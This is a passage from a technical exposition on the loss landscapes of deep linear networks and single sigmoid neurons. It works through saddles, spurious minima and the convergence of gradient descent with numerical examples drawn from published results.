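In the small example, suppose the target for input 1 is $(0,1)$. While the incoming weight is zero, changing the outgoing weights from $(1,0)$ to $(1,\beta)$ leaves the error unchanged. For any nonzero $\beta$, however small, the error then has slope $-2\beta$ in the incoming weight, so a small change in that weight can reduce the error. The original point is therefore not a local minimum.

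Lu and Kawaguchi assume that $X$ and $Y$ have full row rank, meaning that no input variable is a linear combination of the others and likewise for the targets, but they do not need distinct eigenvalues. Classification data with one output per class still violate the rank condition after centring, just as they violated Baldi and Hornik's conditions. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) proves the result for deep networks without the earlier assumptions on the data, so this gap is not serious.

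### The extension to ReLU networks

Kawaguchi also stated the theorem for deep ReLU networks, under two further assumptions that remove the nonlinearity. Each output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from the inputs to that output. A path contributes its input value times the weights along it if every unit on the path is on, and zero otherwise. He assumes that each path is on at random with the same probability $\rho$, and that whether it is on is independent of the inputs and the weights. The average output is then $\rho$ times the output of a linear network, and scaling it by $1/\rho$ makes the two equal. The loss in the theorem is the squared error of this scaled average.

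In a real network, the inputs and weights determine which units are on. A single ReLU unit with weight 1 returns 1 for the input 1 and 0 for the input $-1$. If a coin toss decided whether the unit was on, and the scaling factor were 2, its average outputs for the same inputs would be 1 and $-1$. Its average output would then be a linear function of the input, which no single ReLU unit can compute.

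Kawaguchi calls the independence assumption unrealistic and writes that the theory does not yet apply directly to practice. He improved on earlier work by Choromanska and colleagues by replacing their seven assumptions with weaker versions of two of them. But his result is a theorem about linear networks in another form, so I give it no weight as evidence about ReLU networks. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly describes linear results in general as early but not strong evidence that practical networks lack bad minima.

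### Flat saddles

With two matrices, every saddle is strict under Baldi and Hornik's conditions. Kawaguchi showed that this fails for three or more. The simplest case is a chain of single units with one example, whose input and target are both 1:

$$F(w_1,w_2,w_3)=\tfrac12(1-w_1w_2w_3)^2 .$$

Near the origin, $F\approx\tfrac12-w_1w_2w_3$. The lowest-order change in the error is cubic, so the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is zero at the origin. The origin is still a saddle, because moving to $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ lowers the error by about $\varepsilon^3$ and moving to $(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ raises it by about the same amount.

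Most of the chain's saddles are strict. Away from the global minima, the gradient is zero exactly when at least two of the weights are zero, so the saddles fill the three coordinate axes. Near $(0,0,t)$ the error is approximately $\tfrac12-t\,w_1w_2$, which has a downward curvature of size $|t|$. Only the origin has no curvature, but saddles close to it have very little.

Kawaguchi's theorem guarantees that a saddle is strict if the product of all the matrices except the first and last has rank equal to the narrowest hidden width. In the chain, this condition is $w_2\ne0$. It is not necessary, since $(0,0,t)$ is strict too. His appendix describes the Hessian as zero whenever all the matrices except the last are zero, which is not quite right. With exactly three matrices, the last one must be zero as well, as the curvature at $(0,0,t)$ shows. The corollary still holds because the all-zero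 weights are a flat saddle.

To see what flatness costs, start all the weights at the same small value $a_0$. They remain equal, and under gradient flow their common value $a$ obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt}=a^{L-1}(1-a^L).$$

For two factors, $a$ grows exponentially at first, so escape takes about $\ln(1/a_0)$. For three factors, the relative growth rate is lower when $a$ is smaller, and escape takes about $1/a_0$. For four factors, it takes about $1/(2a_0^2)$. The table gives the time until the product reaches ½.

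| Factors | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the three-factor run from 0.01 needs roughly 1,000 steps. Over the first 500, the error falls by less than 0.00001, so an observer would reasonably conclude that training had finished.

### Stagewise learning

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already worked out how training unfolds over time from certain initial weights. They assume whitened inputs, rescaled and rotated so that $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the identity. Singular value decomposition then splits $\Sigma_{YX}$ into modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength $s_i$. The output directions are the eigenvectors $u_i$ from the previous section, and $\lambda_i=s_i^2$.

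In general the modes compete for the hidden units. Saxe and colleagues choose starting weights for which they do not, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer and evolves alone. For one hidden layer with equal weights on both sides, the strength $u$ that the network has learned for a mode obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u)},$$

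where $u_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each mode stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at $s$, and the time this takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

If two modes have strengths 5 and 1, both start at 0.001, and $\tau=1$, the strong mode is half learned at time 0.85 and the weak one at 3.45. At time 1.5 the network has learned 99.8% of the strong mode and 2% of the weak one. The error then barely changes until the network starts learning the weak mode faster, because the weights are passing close to the saddle where the network fits only the strong mode. When a run moves from saddle to saddle, its error shows plateaus like this one, separated by sudden drops.

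Ordinary small random initial weights do not satisfy the no-competition condition exactly, so Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks starting from such weights. They trained the networks on 32 input patterns with targets generated from a branching tree, and the formula described the learning curves well. It also fitted networks with tanh hidden units on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this fit probably depends on the problem.

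They also trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the best learning rate for each depth. The number of steps levelled off as depth increased, which seems to contradict the table above. The results differ because they started the product of the weights at 0.001 for every depth, whereas the table keeps the starting value of each individual weight the same. With 99 factors, a product of 0.001 requires weights of about 0.93, which are far from the flat saddle at the origin.

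The choice of random initial weights matters for the same reason. A common method draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the layer width, so that each layer preserves the length of a signal on average. But the product of many such matrices shrinks most directions almost to nothing and stretches a few enormously. With these initial weights, learning time on MNIST grew with depth. Starting from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length exactly, made learning time independent of depth.

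### Whether descent arrives, and how long it takes

Wendin and Altafini (2025) explain in their survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, that every run of gradient flow on squared error converges to a critical point. With one hidden layer, the flow avoids strict saddles from almost all starting points. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) studies when the flow reaches global minimisers by treating it as motion on a curved space of matrices. For deeper networks, theorems about strict saddles do not cover flat ones.

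In the chain, gradient flow from almost every start avoids both kinds of saddle and reaches a global minimum. The flow keeps every difference $w_i^2-w_j^2$ constant, and at every saddle at least two weights are zero. A run can therefore end at a saddle only if two of its weights start with exactly the same size, which has probability zero for a random start.

Gradient descent with finite steps needs stronger conditions on its starting point to converge in a reasonable time. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) summarises two earlier results. Bartlett and colleagues started every layer at the identity matrix and trained the product to match a target matrix. For a symmetric target, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially if no eigenvalue is negative, but descent never succeeds if any is negative. In the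 scalar version, for example, weights that all start at 1 with a target of $-1$ shrink together towards zero and stop at the saddle. Arora and colleagues proved fast convergence for a broader set of starting points, but this set does not generally include standard random initialisations.

All the chain's saddles have error ½, so gradient descent cannot approach any of them if it starts with an error below ½ and takes steps small enough that the error never rises.

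Shamir studies gradient descent from standard random starts on chains of $k$ weights, with a loss whose optimum needs a negative product, such as $(w_1\cdots w_k+1)^2$. He proves that the number of steps needed to get within a fixed distance of the lowest loss is at least exponential in $k$, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $k$ grows. This holds even for some very large step sizes. For Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1, the average size of a weight is below 0.8, so the average size of a product of 50 is below 0.00002. Each weight's gradient has the product of all the other weights as a factor, so it is tiny too.

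Starting every weight close to 1 avoids this initial shrinkage, but Shamir proves an exponential lower bound for that case too. The product starts positive and must become negative, so some weight has to cross zero. Suppose one of ten weights starts at 1 and the other nine at 1.08. Gradient flow keeps the differences between the squared weights constant, so the nine have fallen to about 0.41 when the smallest reaches zero. The smallest weight then moves at a speed of about $0.41^9$, or 0.0003. With twenty weights, the speed is about 0.00000004. After the weight crosses zero, the others grow again and training finishes quickly. A nearly matching upper bound shows that descent eventually converges.

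These chains have only one unit per layer, and wider layers might avoid the delay. Shamir tested products of two to eight $25\times25$ matrices with minus the identity as the target, allowing up to a billion steps per run. In at least some of these settings, the number of steps again appeared to grow exponentially with depth. This target is demanding because 25 is odd, which makes its determinant negative, so a product that starts near the identity has to pass through a singular matrix to reach it. Shamir's result rules out a general guarantee of fast training based only on the absence of bad minima. He does not conclude that deep linear networks are untrainable, and he suggests that noise, adaptive step sizes or other starting points might remove the delay.

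Small initial weights also have advantages. According to Wendin and Altafini, networks initialized near the origin learn one mode at a time and tend towards low-rank maps, while networks with larger initial weights learn all the modes together and converge faster.

### Other losses

The theorems so far concern squared error. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, proved that every local minimum is also global for any convex differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, if the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input layer or all at least as wide as the output layer. They made no assumptions about the data. A classifier meets the width condition if every hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes, but an autoencoder with a middle layer narrower than its input and output doesn't meet it.

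Their proof also uses idle directions, along which the weights can change without changing their product. A local minimum with idle directions therefore belongs to a family of local minima. The gradient must be zero at all of them, and together these conditions force the loss to have zero gradient with respect to the product. For a convex loss, that makes the product a global minimum. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) shows that the remaining critical points of such wide linear networks are all saddles.

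Differentiability is essential. Return to the network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs $x$ and $y$, and use the convex loss $|x|+\max(0,1-y)$, which is Laurent and von Brecht's counterexample up to a constant. With an incoming weight of 0 and outgoing weights $(1,0)$, the loss is 1. After small changes it is

$$|w(1+\alpha)|+1-w\beta\;\ge\;1 .$$

The lowest possible loss is 0, so this is a spurious local minimum. Under squared error, turning the outgoing weights slightly was enough to create a direction in which the loss decreases. Here the same change creates a downward slope of only $\beta$, which is too small to offset the upward slope of about 1 on either side of the kink in $|x|$.

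*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) explains that deep linear networks lack bad minima for different reasons depending on their layer widths. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can produce every matrix. These matrices form a convex set, so a convex loss has no bad minima on it. If a hidden layer is narrower than both, the network can only produce matrices of limited rank. These do not form a convex set, and the lack of bad minima depends on special properties of squared error.

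A small change to squared error is enough to break it. Take two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. The input $(1,0)$ has target $(2,0)$, and the input $(0,1)$ has target $(0,1)$. Count an error three times if its target is zero. The loss is still smooth and convex in the outputs. The best map fits the 2 and outputs zero elsewhere, for a loss of 1. Now consider the map that fits the 1 and outputs zero elsewhere, for a loss of 4. If the two outputs with zero targets change by small amounts $p$ and $q$, the rank limit makes the output with target 2 change by about $pq$, and the loss becomes approximately

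$$4-4pq+3(p^2+q^2).$$

This is greater than 4 unless $p=q=0$, so the map is a bad local minimum. With ordinary squared error, the 3 becomes a 1, setting $p=q$ lowers the loss, and the point is one of Baldi and Hornik's saddles. A second hidden unit would remove the bad minimum. Trager and colleagues prove that for convex losses, every bad local minimum of a linear network comes, like this one, from the limited set of maps the network can represent, and not from how the layers' weights multiply.

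### Weight penalties

That conclusion fails once the loss includes a penalty on the size of each layer's weights, a common addition in practice. The penalty depends on the individual matrices, so the loss is no longer a function of their product alone. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study

$$\|W_L\cdots W_1-Y\|^2+\sum_l\lambda_l\|W_l\|^2 ,$$

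which corresponds to squared error with orthogonal inputs. For two matrices, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. For three or more, there can be spurious local minima.

The chain shows where they come from. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2)$ to $\tfrac12(1-w_1w_2w_3)^2$ turns the flat saddle at the origin into a local minimum, because the original error has no curvature there and even the smallest penalty makes the surface curve upwards in every direction. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.5 at the origin but 0.145 when all three weights are about 0.97. If the weights start out equal, gradient flow from any positive value below about 0.1 returns to zero. This includes the start at 0.01, which escaped after 99 units of time without the penalty. With two factors, the origin remains a saddle, because its downward curvature is 1 and a penalty of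 0.1 is too weak to cancel it.

The classification by Chen and colleagues implies that, in larger networks with small enough penalties, a map that has learned only the strongest few modes can be a local minimum. Without a penalty, the same map would be a saddle that only delays descent. However, the penalty also removes flat saddles, except when the product of the $\lambda_l$ takes certain exact values that depend on the singular values of $Y$. Descent from a random start should then reach a local minimum, but possibly a bad one.

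A penalty on the linear map computed by the whole network doesn't necessarily create bad local minima. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) study a penalty that discourages the output from changing when the input is transformed in a given way, such as by a rotation. Under squared error, the penalty adds critical points to the loss surface, but all critical points except the global optimum are saddles, even when the network has a bottleneck.

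## One sigmoid neuron on separable classes: a minimum that misclassifies

A single sigmoid neuron has one layer of weights, so its error surface has none of the saddles that come from multiplying layers together. If the two classes are linearly separable, the perceptron rule always finds weights that separate them. Gradient descent on squared error can fail to separate them, even when it reaches the global minimum.

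In *Gradient descent fails to separate*, Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1988) proved that gradient descent can fail to separate separable classes. They used several sets of vectors, some of which produce no spurious local minima. Their longer paper, *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed* (1989), gives an example in which the error surface has a unique minimum that does not separate the classes, so gradient descent must fail. In another example, with only four vectors in the plane, local minima with a large basin of attraction make failure likely.

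### A thousand easy points and one hard one

The arithmetic is simpler if each input is multiplied by its class sign, $+1$ or $-1$. Call the result $v$. The neuron then classifies an example correctly exactly when $w\cdot v>0$, and because tanh is an odd function, every example has the same positive target $b$. The squared error is

$$E(w)=\sum_v \big(b-\tanh(w\cdot v)\big)^2 .$$

In one example, $b=0.9$, the neuron has no bias, and the training set contains a thousand copies of $(1,0)$, a thousand of $(0,1)$ and one of $(-2,1)$. Weights of $(1,3)$ give these vectors sums of 1, 3 and 1, so they classify all 2,001 examples correctly. The perceptron rule finds these weights after eight corrections if it starts from zero, takes the vectors in the order given and counts a sum of zero as a mistake.

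Squared error is lower at weights that misclassify the last vector. Since tanh reaches 0.9 at 1.47, weights of $(1.47,1.47)$ give all 2,000 easy examples the target output. The last vector gets a sum of $-1.47$ and an output of $-0.9$ instead of $0.9$, so the total error is $1.8^2=3.24$. The separating weights $(1,3)$ have an error of 28.2. Almost all of it comes from the easy examples, which the neuron classifies correctly but with outputs of 0.76 and 0.995 instead of 0.9.

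Any weights with a total error of at most 3.24 misclassify the last vector. With an error that low, each easy example can miss its target by at most $\sqrt{3.24/1000}\approx0.057$. This forces $w_1\ge1.23$ and $w_2\le1.91$, so the last vector's sum, $-2w_1+w_2$, is at most $-0.55$. The gradient vanishes only at the global minimum, near $(1.45,1.48)$, where the error is 3.22, so the surface has no other minimum. Weights that separate the classes have an error of at least 9.6.

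The cause is the penalty for overshooting. Gradient flow moves the weights by the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by

$$g(w\cdot v),\qquad g(s)=2(b-\tanh s)(1-\tanh^2 s).$$

When an output exceeds its target, $g$ is negative, and the example pulls the weights back towards the decision boundary even though the example is on the correct side. Classifying the last vector correctly without lowering $w_1$ much requires raising $w_2$ to about 2.9. Each copy of $(0,1)$ then has an output of 0.994, which adds 0.009 to the loss. Over a thousand copies, this increase is larger than any reduction the neuron could achieve on the last vector.

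The global minimum fails to separate the classes only if there are more than 300 copies of each easy vector for one hard vector. With 100 copies of each easy vector instead of 1,000, weights of $(1.47,4.42)$ have an error of 0.99, and the global minimum separates the classes.

Wittner and Denker (1988), in *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*, built a similar example from many symmetric pairs of vectors and one vector pointing elsewhere. Their construction also works with a linear output, for the same reason that the earlier least-squares line misclassified one of five inputs.

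### Four vectors and a large basin

The lecture slides *Neural Networks* (2017) give four vectors and credit them to Brady and colleagues. The positive class contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-t)$, with $t$ large, and the negative class contains $(-1,0)$. The neuron has a bias. A vertical line just left of the origin separates the classes.

Without $(0,-t)$, a tanh neuron with targets of $\pm0.9$ fits the other three examples exactly with weights of $(1.47,1.47)$ and a bias of zero. When the fourth example is added with $t=10$, its weighted sum is $-14.7$, so the output is almost exactly $-1$ and the error is $1.9^2=3.61$. But the sigmoid is so flat there that the example contributes less than $10^{-10}$ to the gradient for the weights. The three-point solution is therefore still a local minimum, up to a negligible shift. This minimum is spurious, because weights of $(2.94,0)$ with a bias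 of 1.47 classify all four examples correctly with an error of 0.01.

In this failure, the neuron's output for one vector is so far from its target that the vector contributes almost nothing to the gradient. In the worked example, the hard vector made a normal contribution, but a thousand other vectors cancelled it.

The slides' claim that backpropagation will find the bad minimum "nearly all the time" seems too strong. For $t=10$, if the weights put the fourth vector exactly on the boundary, its own contribution to the gradient raises its sum at a rate of about 182, while the other three vectors together can lower it at a rate of at most about 22. Under gradient flow, the fourth vector therefore stays on the correct side once there. A run that starts with all weights at zero moves it to the correct side immediately and never reaches the bad minimum. A run that starts with $w_2=0.5$ and the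 rest at zero does end there, because the fourth vector's sum is already $-5$ and its contribution to the gradient for $w_2$ is a hundred times smaller than that of $(0,1)$. If $t$ is very large and the starting weights are symmetric about zero, roughly half of the runs should fail. The basin is still large, but very small starting weights avoid it for moderate $t$.

### Targets at the limits of the sigmoid

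Sontag and Sussmann noted that the construction of Brady and colleagues depends critically on targets short of the sigmoid's limiting values, such as the customary 0.1 and 0.9. A tanh output cannot overshoot a target of 1. With that target in the worked example, the easy vectors keep pulling the weights outwards, but more and more weakly, until the last vector's pull is stronger. Gradient flow from small starting weights then separates the classes.

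Limiting targets are not a general cure, because a saturated neuron can still misclassify a vector and get almost no gradient from it. Wittner and Denker proved this with two vectors in the plane, and the vectors $(2,1)$ and $(-10,1)$ show how their argument works. Both need a positive weighted sum, which weights of $(0,1)$ provide. If training starts from $(1,1)$ instead, the sums are 3 and $-9$, so the neuron classifies the first vector correctly and misclassifies the second. Yet the gradient of the error with respect to the weighted sum is 400 times larger for the first vector, because the curve is much flatter at an output near $-1$ than at 0.995.

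The weights therefore move in roughly the direction $(2,1)$, to the right of the diagonal $w_1=w_2$. They cannot cross back, because everywhere on the diagonal beyond $(0.5,0.5)$ the first vector's pull is more than 11 times the second's, which is enough to point the flow to the right. Both pulls raise $w_2$, so the weights never return to the region near zero where the balance is different. To the right of the diagonal, $-10w_1+w_2$ is always negative, so the neuron never classifies the second vector correctly.

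This surface has no critical point. Moving in a separating direction always lowers the error, which approaches zero only at infinity. Descent also goes to infinity, but in the wrong direction, and the error stays above 1, much as it did on the one-weight curve $(w+1)^2/(w^2+1)$.

### Threshold error

Sontag and Sussmann kept the targets inside the sigmoid's range and removed the charge for overshooting. Their threshold error, also called threshold-LMS, costs an example nothing once its output is at or beyond the target:

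$$h(s)=\begin{cases}(b-\tanh s)^2 & \text{if } \tanh s<b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad 0<b<1 .$$

Sontag (1989) suggested cut-offs of 0.75 for one class and 0.25 for the other for a logistic unit in a newsgroup post, *BP, local minima, perceptrons*. Sontag and Sussmann (1991) published the theorem in full in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do*. For networks without hidden units on separable data, it states that every local minimum of the threshold error is global and that gradient flow from any starting weights separates the classes in finite time. They call it a precise analogue of the perceptron theorem.

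The first part takes one line. Let $w^*$ be any separating weights, so that $w^*\cdot v>0$ for every example. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}E(w+\varepsilon w^*)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\sum_v h'(w\cdot v)\,(w^*\cdot v)<0$$

whenever at least one output is short of its target, because $h'$ is negative for that example and never positive for any other. Moving along a separating direction always lowers the error until it reaches zero, so the gradient cannot vanish anywhere else. Ordinary squared error breaks the argument at a single step: $h'$ is positive for outputs that overshoot, and the terms can cancel.

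If the flow converges to finite weights, those weights must have zero error, with every sum at least 1.47 when $b=0.9$, so each sum must have become positive at some finite time. The theorem also rules out the other possibility, that the weights diverge to infinity without separating the classes, as they did with a target of 1.

With the repair, the flow in the worked example starts at $(1.47,1.47)$, very near the old minimum. The last vector pulls $w_1$ down and $w_2$ up. A thousand copies of $(1,0)$ hold $w_1$ just below 1.47, but the copies of $(0,1)$ stop pulling on $w_2$ once it passes 1.47. The flow separates the classes when $w_2$ reaches about 2.9 and ends near $(1.47,4.42)$, where the error is zero.

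The finite time to separation can still be long, because threshold error does not prevent saturation. With a cut-off of 0.9, the vectors $(2,1)$ and $(-10,1)$ no longer trap the flow that starts at $(1,1)$. The first vector is already past its target and contributes no gradient, so nothing opposes the tiny gradient from the second. Separation then takes about 21,000 units of time, compared with about three from $(0.5,0.5)$.

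### Cross-entropy and the maximum margin

Wittner and Denker gave conditions on the loss that deal with both overshooting and saturation. They call an error function "well formed" if its loss per example, $h(s)$, never increases with $s$, is bounded below, and has slope at most $-\epsilon$ for some fixed $\epsilon>0$ whenever $s\le0$. With such an error function, gradient flow on separable data always separates the classes.

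The proof resembles the one for perceptrons. Suppose some example stays misclassified. If $w^*\cdot v\ge\lambda$ for every example, then $w^*\cdot w$ grows at a rate of at least $\epsilon\lambda$, so the weights move at a speed of at least $\epsilon\lambda/\|w^*\|$. Under gradient flow the error falls at the square of that speed, so it would fall without limit, which contradicts its lower bound.

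Threshold error with a sigmoid fails the condition on strength because its push approaches zero for very negative sums. Sontag and Sussmann therefore needed a different argument for finite time. Cross-entropy meets all three conditions. For a logistic output and targets of 0 and 1, it equals $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ per example, and its push is $1/(1+e^s)$, which is at least ½ for every misclassified example and close to 1 for a badly misclassified one.

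Training a single neuron in this way is logistic regression. In the worked example, the thousand copies of $(1,0)$ and the single $(-2,1)$ balance when $w_1$ is between 6 and 7. Meanwhile $w_2$ keeps growing, quickly at first and then by about 1 or slightly less per unit of time. If the weights start at zero, the flow separates the classes after about 8 units of time, near $(6.8,13.6)$.

Gradient descent keeps increasing the weights even after they separate the classes. On separable data, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the one farthest from its nearest example. This happens even though the loss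 has no margin term, because the loss has an exponential tail. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest sums contribute almost all of the remaining gradient.

For the worked example, the maximum-margin direction happens to be $(1,3)$. The thousandfold repetition has no effect on this limit, but it delays the approach. At large times $t$ the flow follows

$$w_1\approx\ln t+4.96,\qquad w_2\approx3\ln t+8.83 ,$$

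where the first constant is $\ln(1000/7)$. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ should tend to 3. It is 2.49 at $t=1{,}000$, 2.68 at a million and 2.81 at a million million. The loss, about $10/t$, falls much faster than the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow improvement in the margin can help explain why it pays to continue training after every training example is correct, even when the loss on held-out data is rising. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that standard bounds on generalisation favour separators with large margins.

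Whether the result holds depends on how fast the loss falls for large sums. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and to linear networks of any depth. Losses with heavier tails do not lead to the maximum margin. With a fixed step size, the distance from the maximum margin shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, even for exponential tails, which converge fastest in this family.

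Gradient descent on threshold error has no such tendency, because the gradient is zero once every output reaches the cut-off. In the worked example, starting weights of $(2,10)$ already have zero error, so they never change, even though their margin is smaller than that of $(1,3)$.

### Large steps

Classical theory requires a step size below $2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the loss, so that every step lowers the loss. In the worked example, $\beta$ is about 251, so the limit is about 0.008. At a step size of 0.005, the 8 units of time until separation take about 1,600 steps.

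Much larger steps can work too. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) summarises results by Wu and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that gradient descent on separable logistic regression can converge with any step size, and in 2024 that a large step size can speed up convergence despite causing instability. The loss may go up and down for a while before it falls steadily, a regime researchers call the edge of stability.

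With a step size of 1, the first step in the worked example takes the weights from zero to $(499,500.5)$. The easy examples are then so far on the correct side that their gradient is essentially zero, while the last vector has a weighted sum of $-497.5$. Every later step adds almost exactly $(-2,1)$ to the weights, which raises that sum by 5, and the neuron separates the classes after 101 steps. This is the perceptron rule applied to all the examples at once. When the weights are huge, the logistic factor multiplying each vector in the update is close to 1 for a mistake and close to 0 otherwise, so each step of gradient descent on cross-entropy adds approximately the sum of the misclassified vectors to the weights.

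Large steps improve the loss but not necessarily the margin. After 1,000 such steps the loss is about 0.0002, but the weights are near $(297,602)$, a ratio of 2.03. The last vector's sum then grows only logarithmically, and would need more than $10^{80}$ steps to match a first weight in the hundreds. Small steps would bring the direction of the weights closer to $(1,3)$ much sooner.

The proven convergence rates for the loss have improved quickly. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) gives the classical rate as $1/T$ after $T$ steps. A sufficiently large constant step improves this to $1/T^2$, after an oscillating phase of about $T/2$ steps. The same paper proves exponential convergence for a simple schedule of increasing steps that never enters the unstable regime, so the speed does not come from instability. *Improved Convergence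 of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves a substantially faster rate for large constant steps in any dimension. For more than two classes, *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) reports that higher accuracy need not require more steps.

### From the counterexamples to practice

Switching to cross-entropy removes the failure only if the targets are 0 and 1. If a programmer keeps targets of 0.1 and 0.9, a practice now called label smoothing, overshooting the 0.9 target raises the loss again. The slope of the loss with respect to the weighted sum is the output minus the target, which is positive for an output of 0.95. In the worked example, the minimum again misclassifies the last vector.

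Penalizing large weights has the same effect. Adding $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ to the cross-entropy of the worked example gives a strictly convex surface with a single minimum at about $(4.96,5.42)$, where the last vector's sum is $-4.5$. This penalty is weak when spread over 2,001 examples. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that large steps speed up descent to the finite minimum of such a loss, but here faster descent would only reach the misclassifying weights sooner.

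Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose. Weights near $(1.47,1.47)$ classify 2,000 of the 2,001 training examples correctly, or 99.95%. If the last vector is mislabelled, ignoring it is the better choice. The *Neural Networks* slides argue for this behaviour in general, because adding one training example may change a perceptron drastically but hardly changes a neuron trained by gradient descent, which is therefore less sensitive to the particular sample. If the last vector is instead a genuine case of a rare disease, the average error is the wrong thing to minimise.

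The counterexamples from Brady and colleagues disprove the presumption that, apart from local minima, backpropagation finds the best weights for a problem. The researchers don't estimate how often real data behave this way. Their constructions rely on a lopsided ratio of easy to hard examples or on an input far larger than the rest, and a practitioner can look for both before training. Rescaling the inputs helps with the oversized input. Lopsided ratios are common wherever one kind of case is rare, and there a low training error is weak evidence that the neuron has learned the rare cases.

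## One sigmoid neuron on classes no line separates: false minima

Threshold error removes every false minimum of a single sigmoid neuron when the classes are separable. If no line separates them, false minima can remain even with both threshold error and targets at the sigmoid's limits. Sontag and Sussmann proved this in 1989 with 125 training examples whose inputs and targets are all $+1$ or $-1$. Earlier counterexamples used real-valued inputs.

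### The 125 examples

The neuron has five weights and no bias, and it outputs the tanh of its weighted sum. Every example has target 1.

| Input vectors | Copies of each |
|---|---|
| five vectors, each with $-1$ in two positions (4 and 5; 3 and 5; 2 and 4; 1 and 4; 1 and 5) and $+1$ in the other three | 15 |
| the negatives of these five | 1 |
| $(-1,-1,-1,-1,-1)$ | 45 |

The paper lists the last vector as all $+1$, but the derivation needs it to be all $-1$. With all $+1$, the 45 copies would agree with the vectors that appear fifteen times, and the supposed false minimum would be almost exactly the global one.

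No weights can give both a vector and its negative a positive weighted sum, so the data are not separable. Since $-v$ with target 1 is equivalent to $v$ with target $-1$, each of the five vectors in effect appears fifteen times with target 1 and once with target $-1$. The same sign change can make the first component of every vector equal to 1, which turns the first weight into a bias and leaves four inputs.

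An example with weighted sum $s$ has error $(1-\tanh s)^2=4/(1+e^{2s})^2$. Sontag and Sussmann replace each weight $x_i$ with the positive number $\xi_i=e^{2x_i}$. For an input $v$, the quantity $u=e^{2v\cdot x}$ is then a product of factors $\xi_i$ or $1/\xi_i$, so the error becomes a ratio of polynomials. Fifteen copies of $v$ and one of $-v$ together cost

$$h(u)=\frac{4\,(15+u^2)}{(1+u)^2},\qquad h'(u)=\frac{8\,(u-15)}{(1+u)^3}.$$

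The cost has its only minimum, 3.75, at $u=15$, the ratio of the two counts. The neuron's output for $v$ is then 0.875, the average of fifteen labels of 1 and one of $-1$.

All five pairs reach their minimum at the same point. Each of the five vectors has three components of $+1$ and two of $-1$, so setting every $\xi_i$ to 15 gives $u=15^3/15^2=15$ for each pair. In the original weights, this point is $x_i=\tfrac12\ln15\approx1.354$. The vectors are linearly independent, so no other weights give $u=15$ for all five pairs.

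The 45 copies of the last vector have a weighted sum of $-6.77$ there. Their outputs are almost exactly $-1$, and each copy adds 4 to the loss, for a total of 180. But the sigmoid is so flat at that sum that all 45 copies together contribute a slope of less than 0.001 in each weight. The loss from the five pairs curves upwards in every direction, so this slope moves its minimum by less than 0.002 in any weight. Sontag and Sussmann make the argument rigorous with a lemma. If a function has a critical point at the centre of a ball of radius $r$ and curvature of at least $C$ throughout the ball, then adding a term with slope at most $A$ leaves a local minimum inside the ball, provided $Cr>2A$.

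The error at this minimum is $18.75+180$, or about 199. At zero weights every output is 0 and every example contributes 1, so the error is 125, which proves that the minimum is spurious. At $(1.354,1.354,1.354,-10,-10)$ the error is only 19, because four pairs still contribute 3.75 each, the fifth contributes 4, and the 45 copies add almost nothing. No weights can have an error below 18.75. The false minimum misclassifies 50 of the 125 examples, while the weights with error 19 misclassify only five, the fewest possible.

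Gradient flow from ordinary starting weights does not end in this minimum. The flow never raises the error, so it cannot reach the minimum from zero weights or any other starting point with an error below 198.7. The minimum is also shallow, since lowering the last two weights together raises the error by only about 0.2 before the error falls towards 19. The construction disproves the folk belief that a network without hidden units has no spurious minima, but it's weak evidence that training gets stuck in them.

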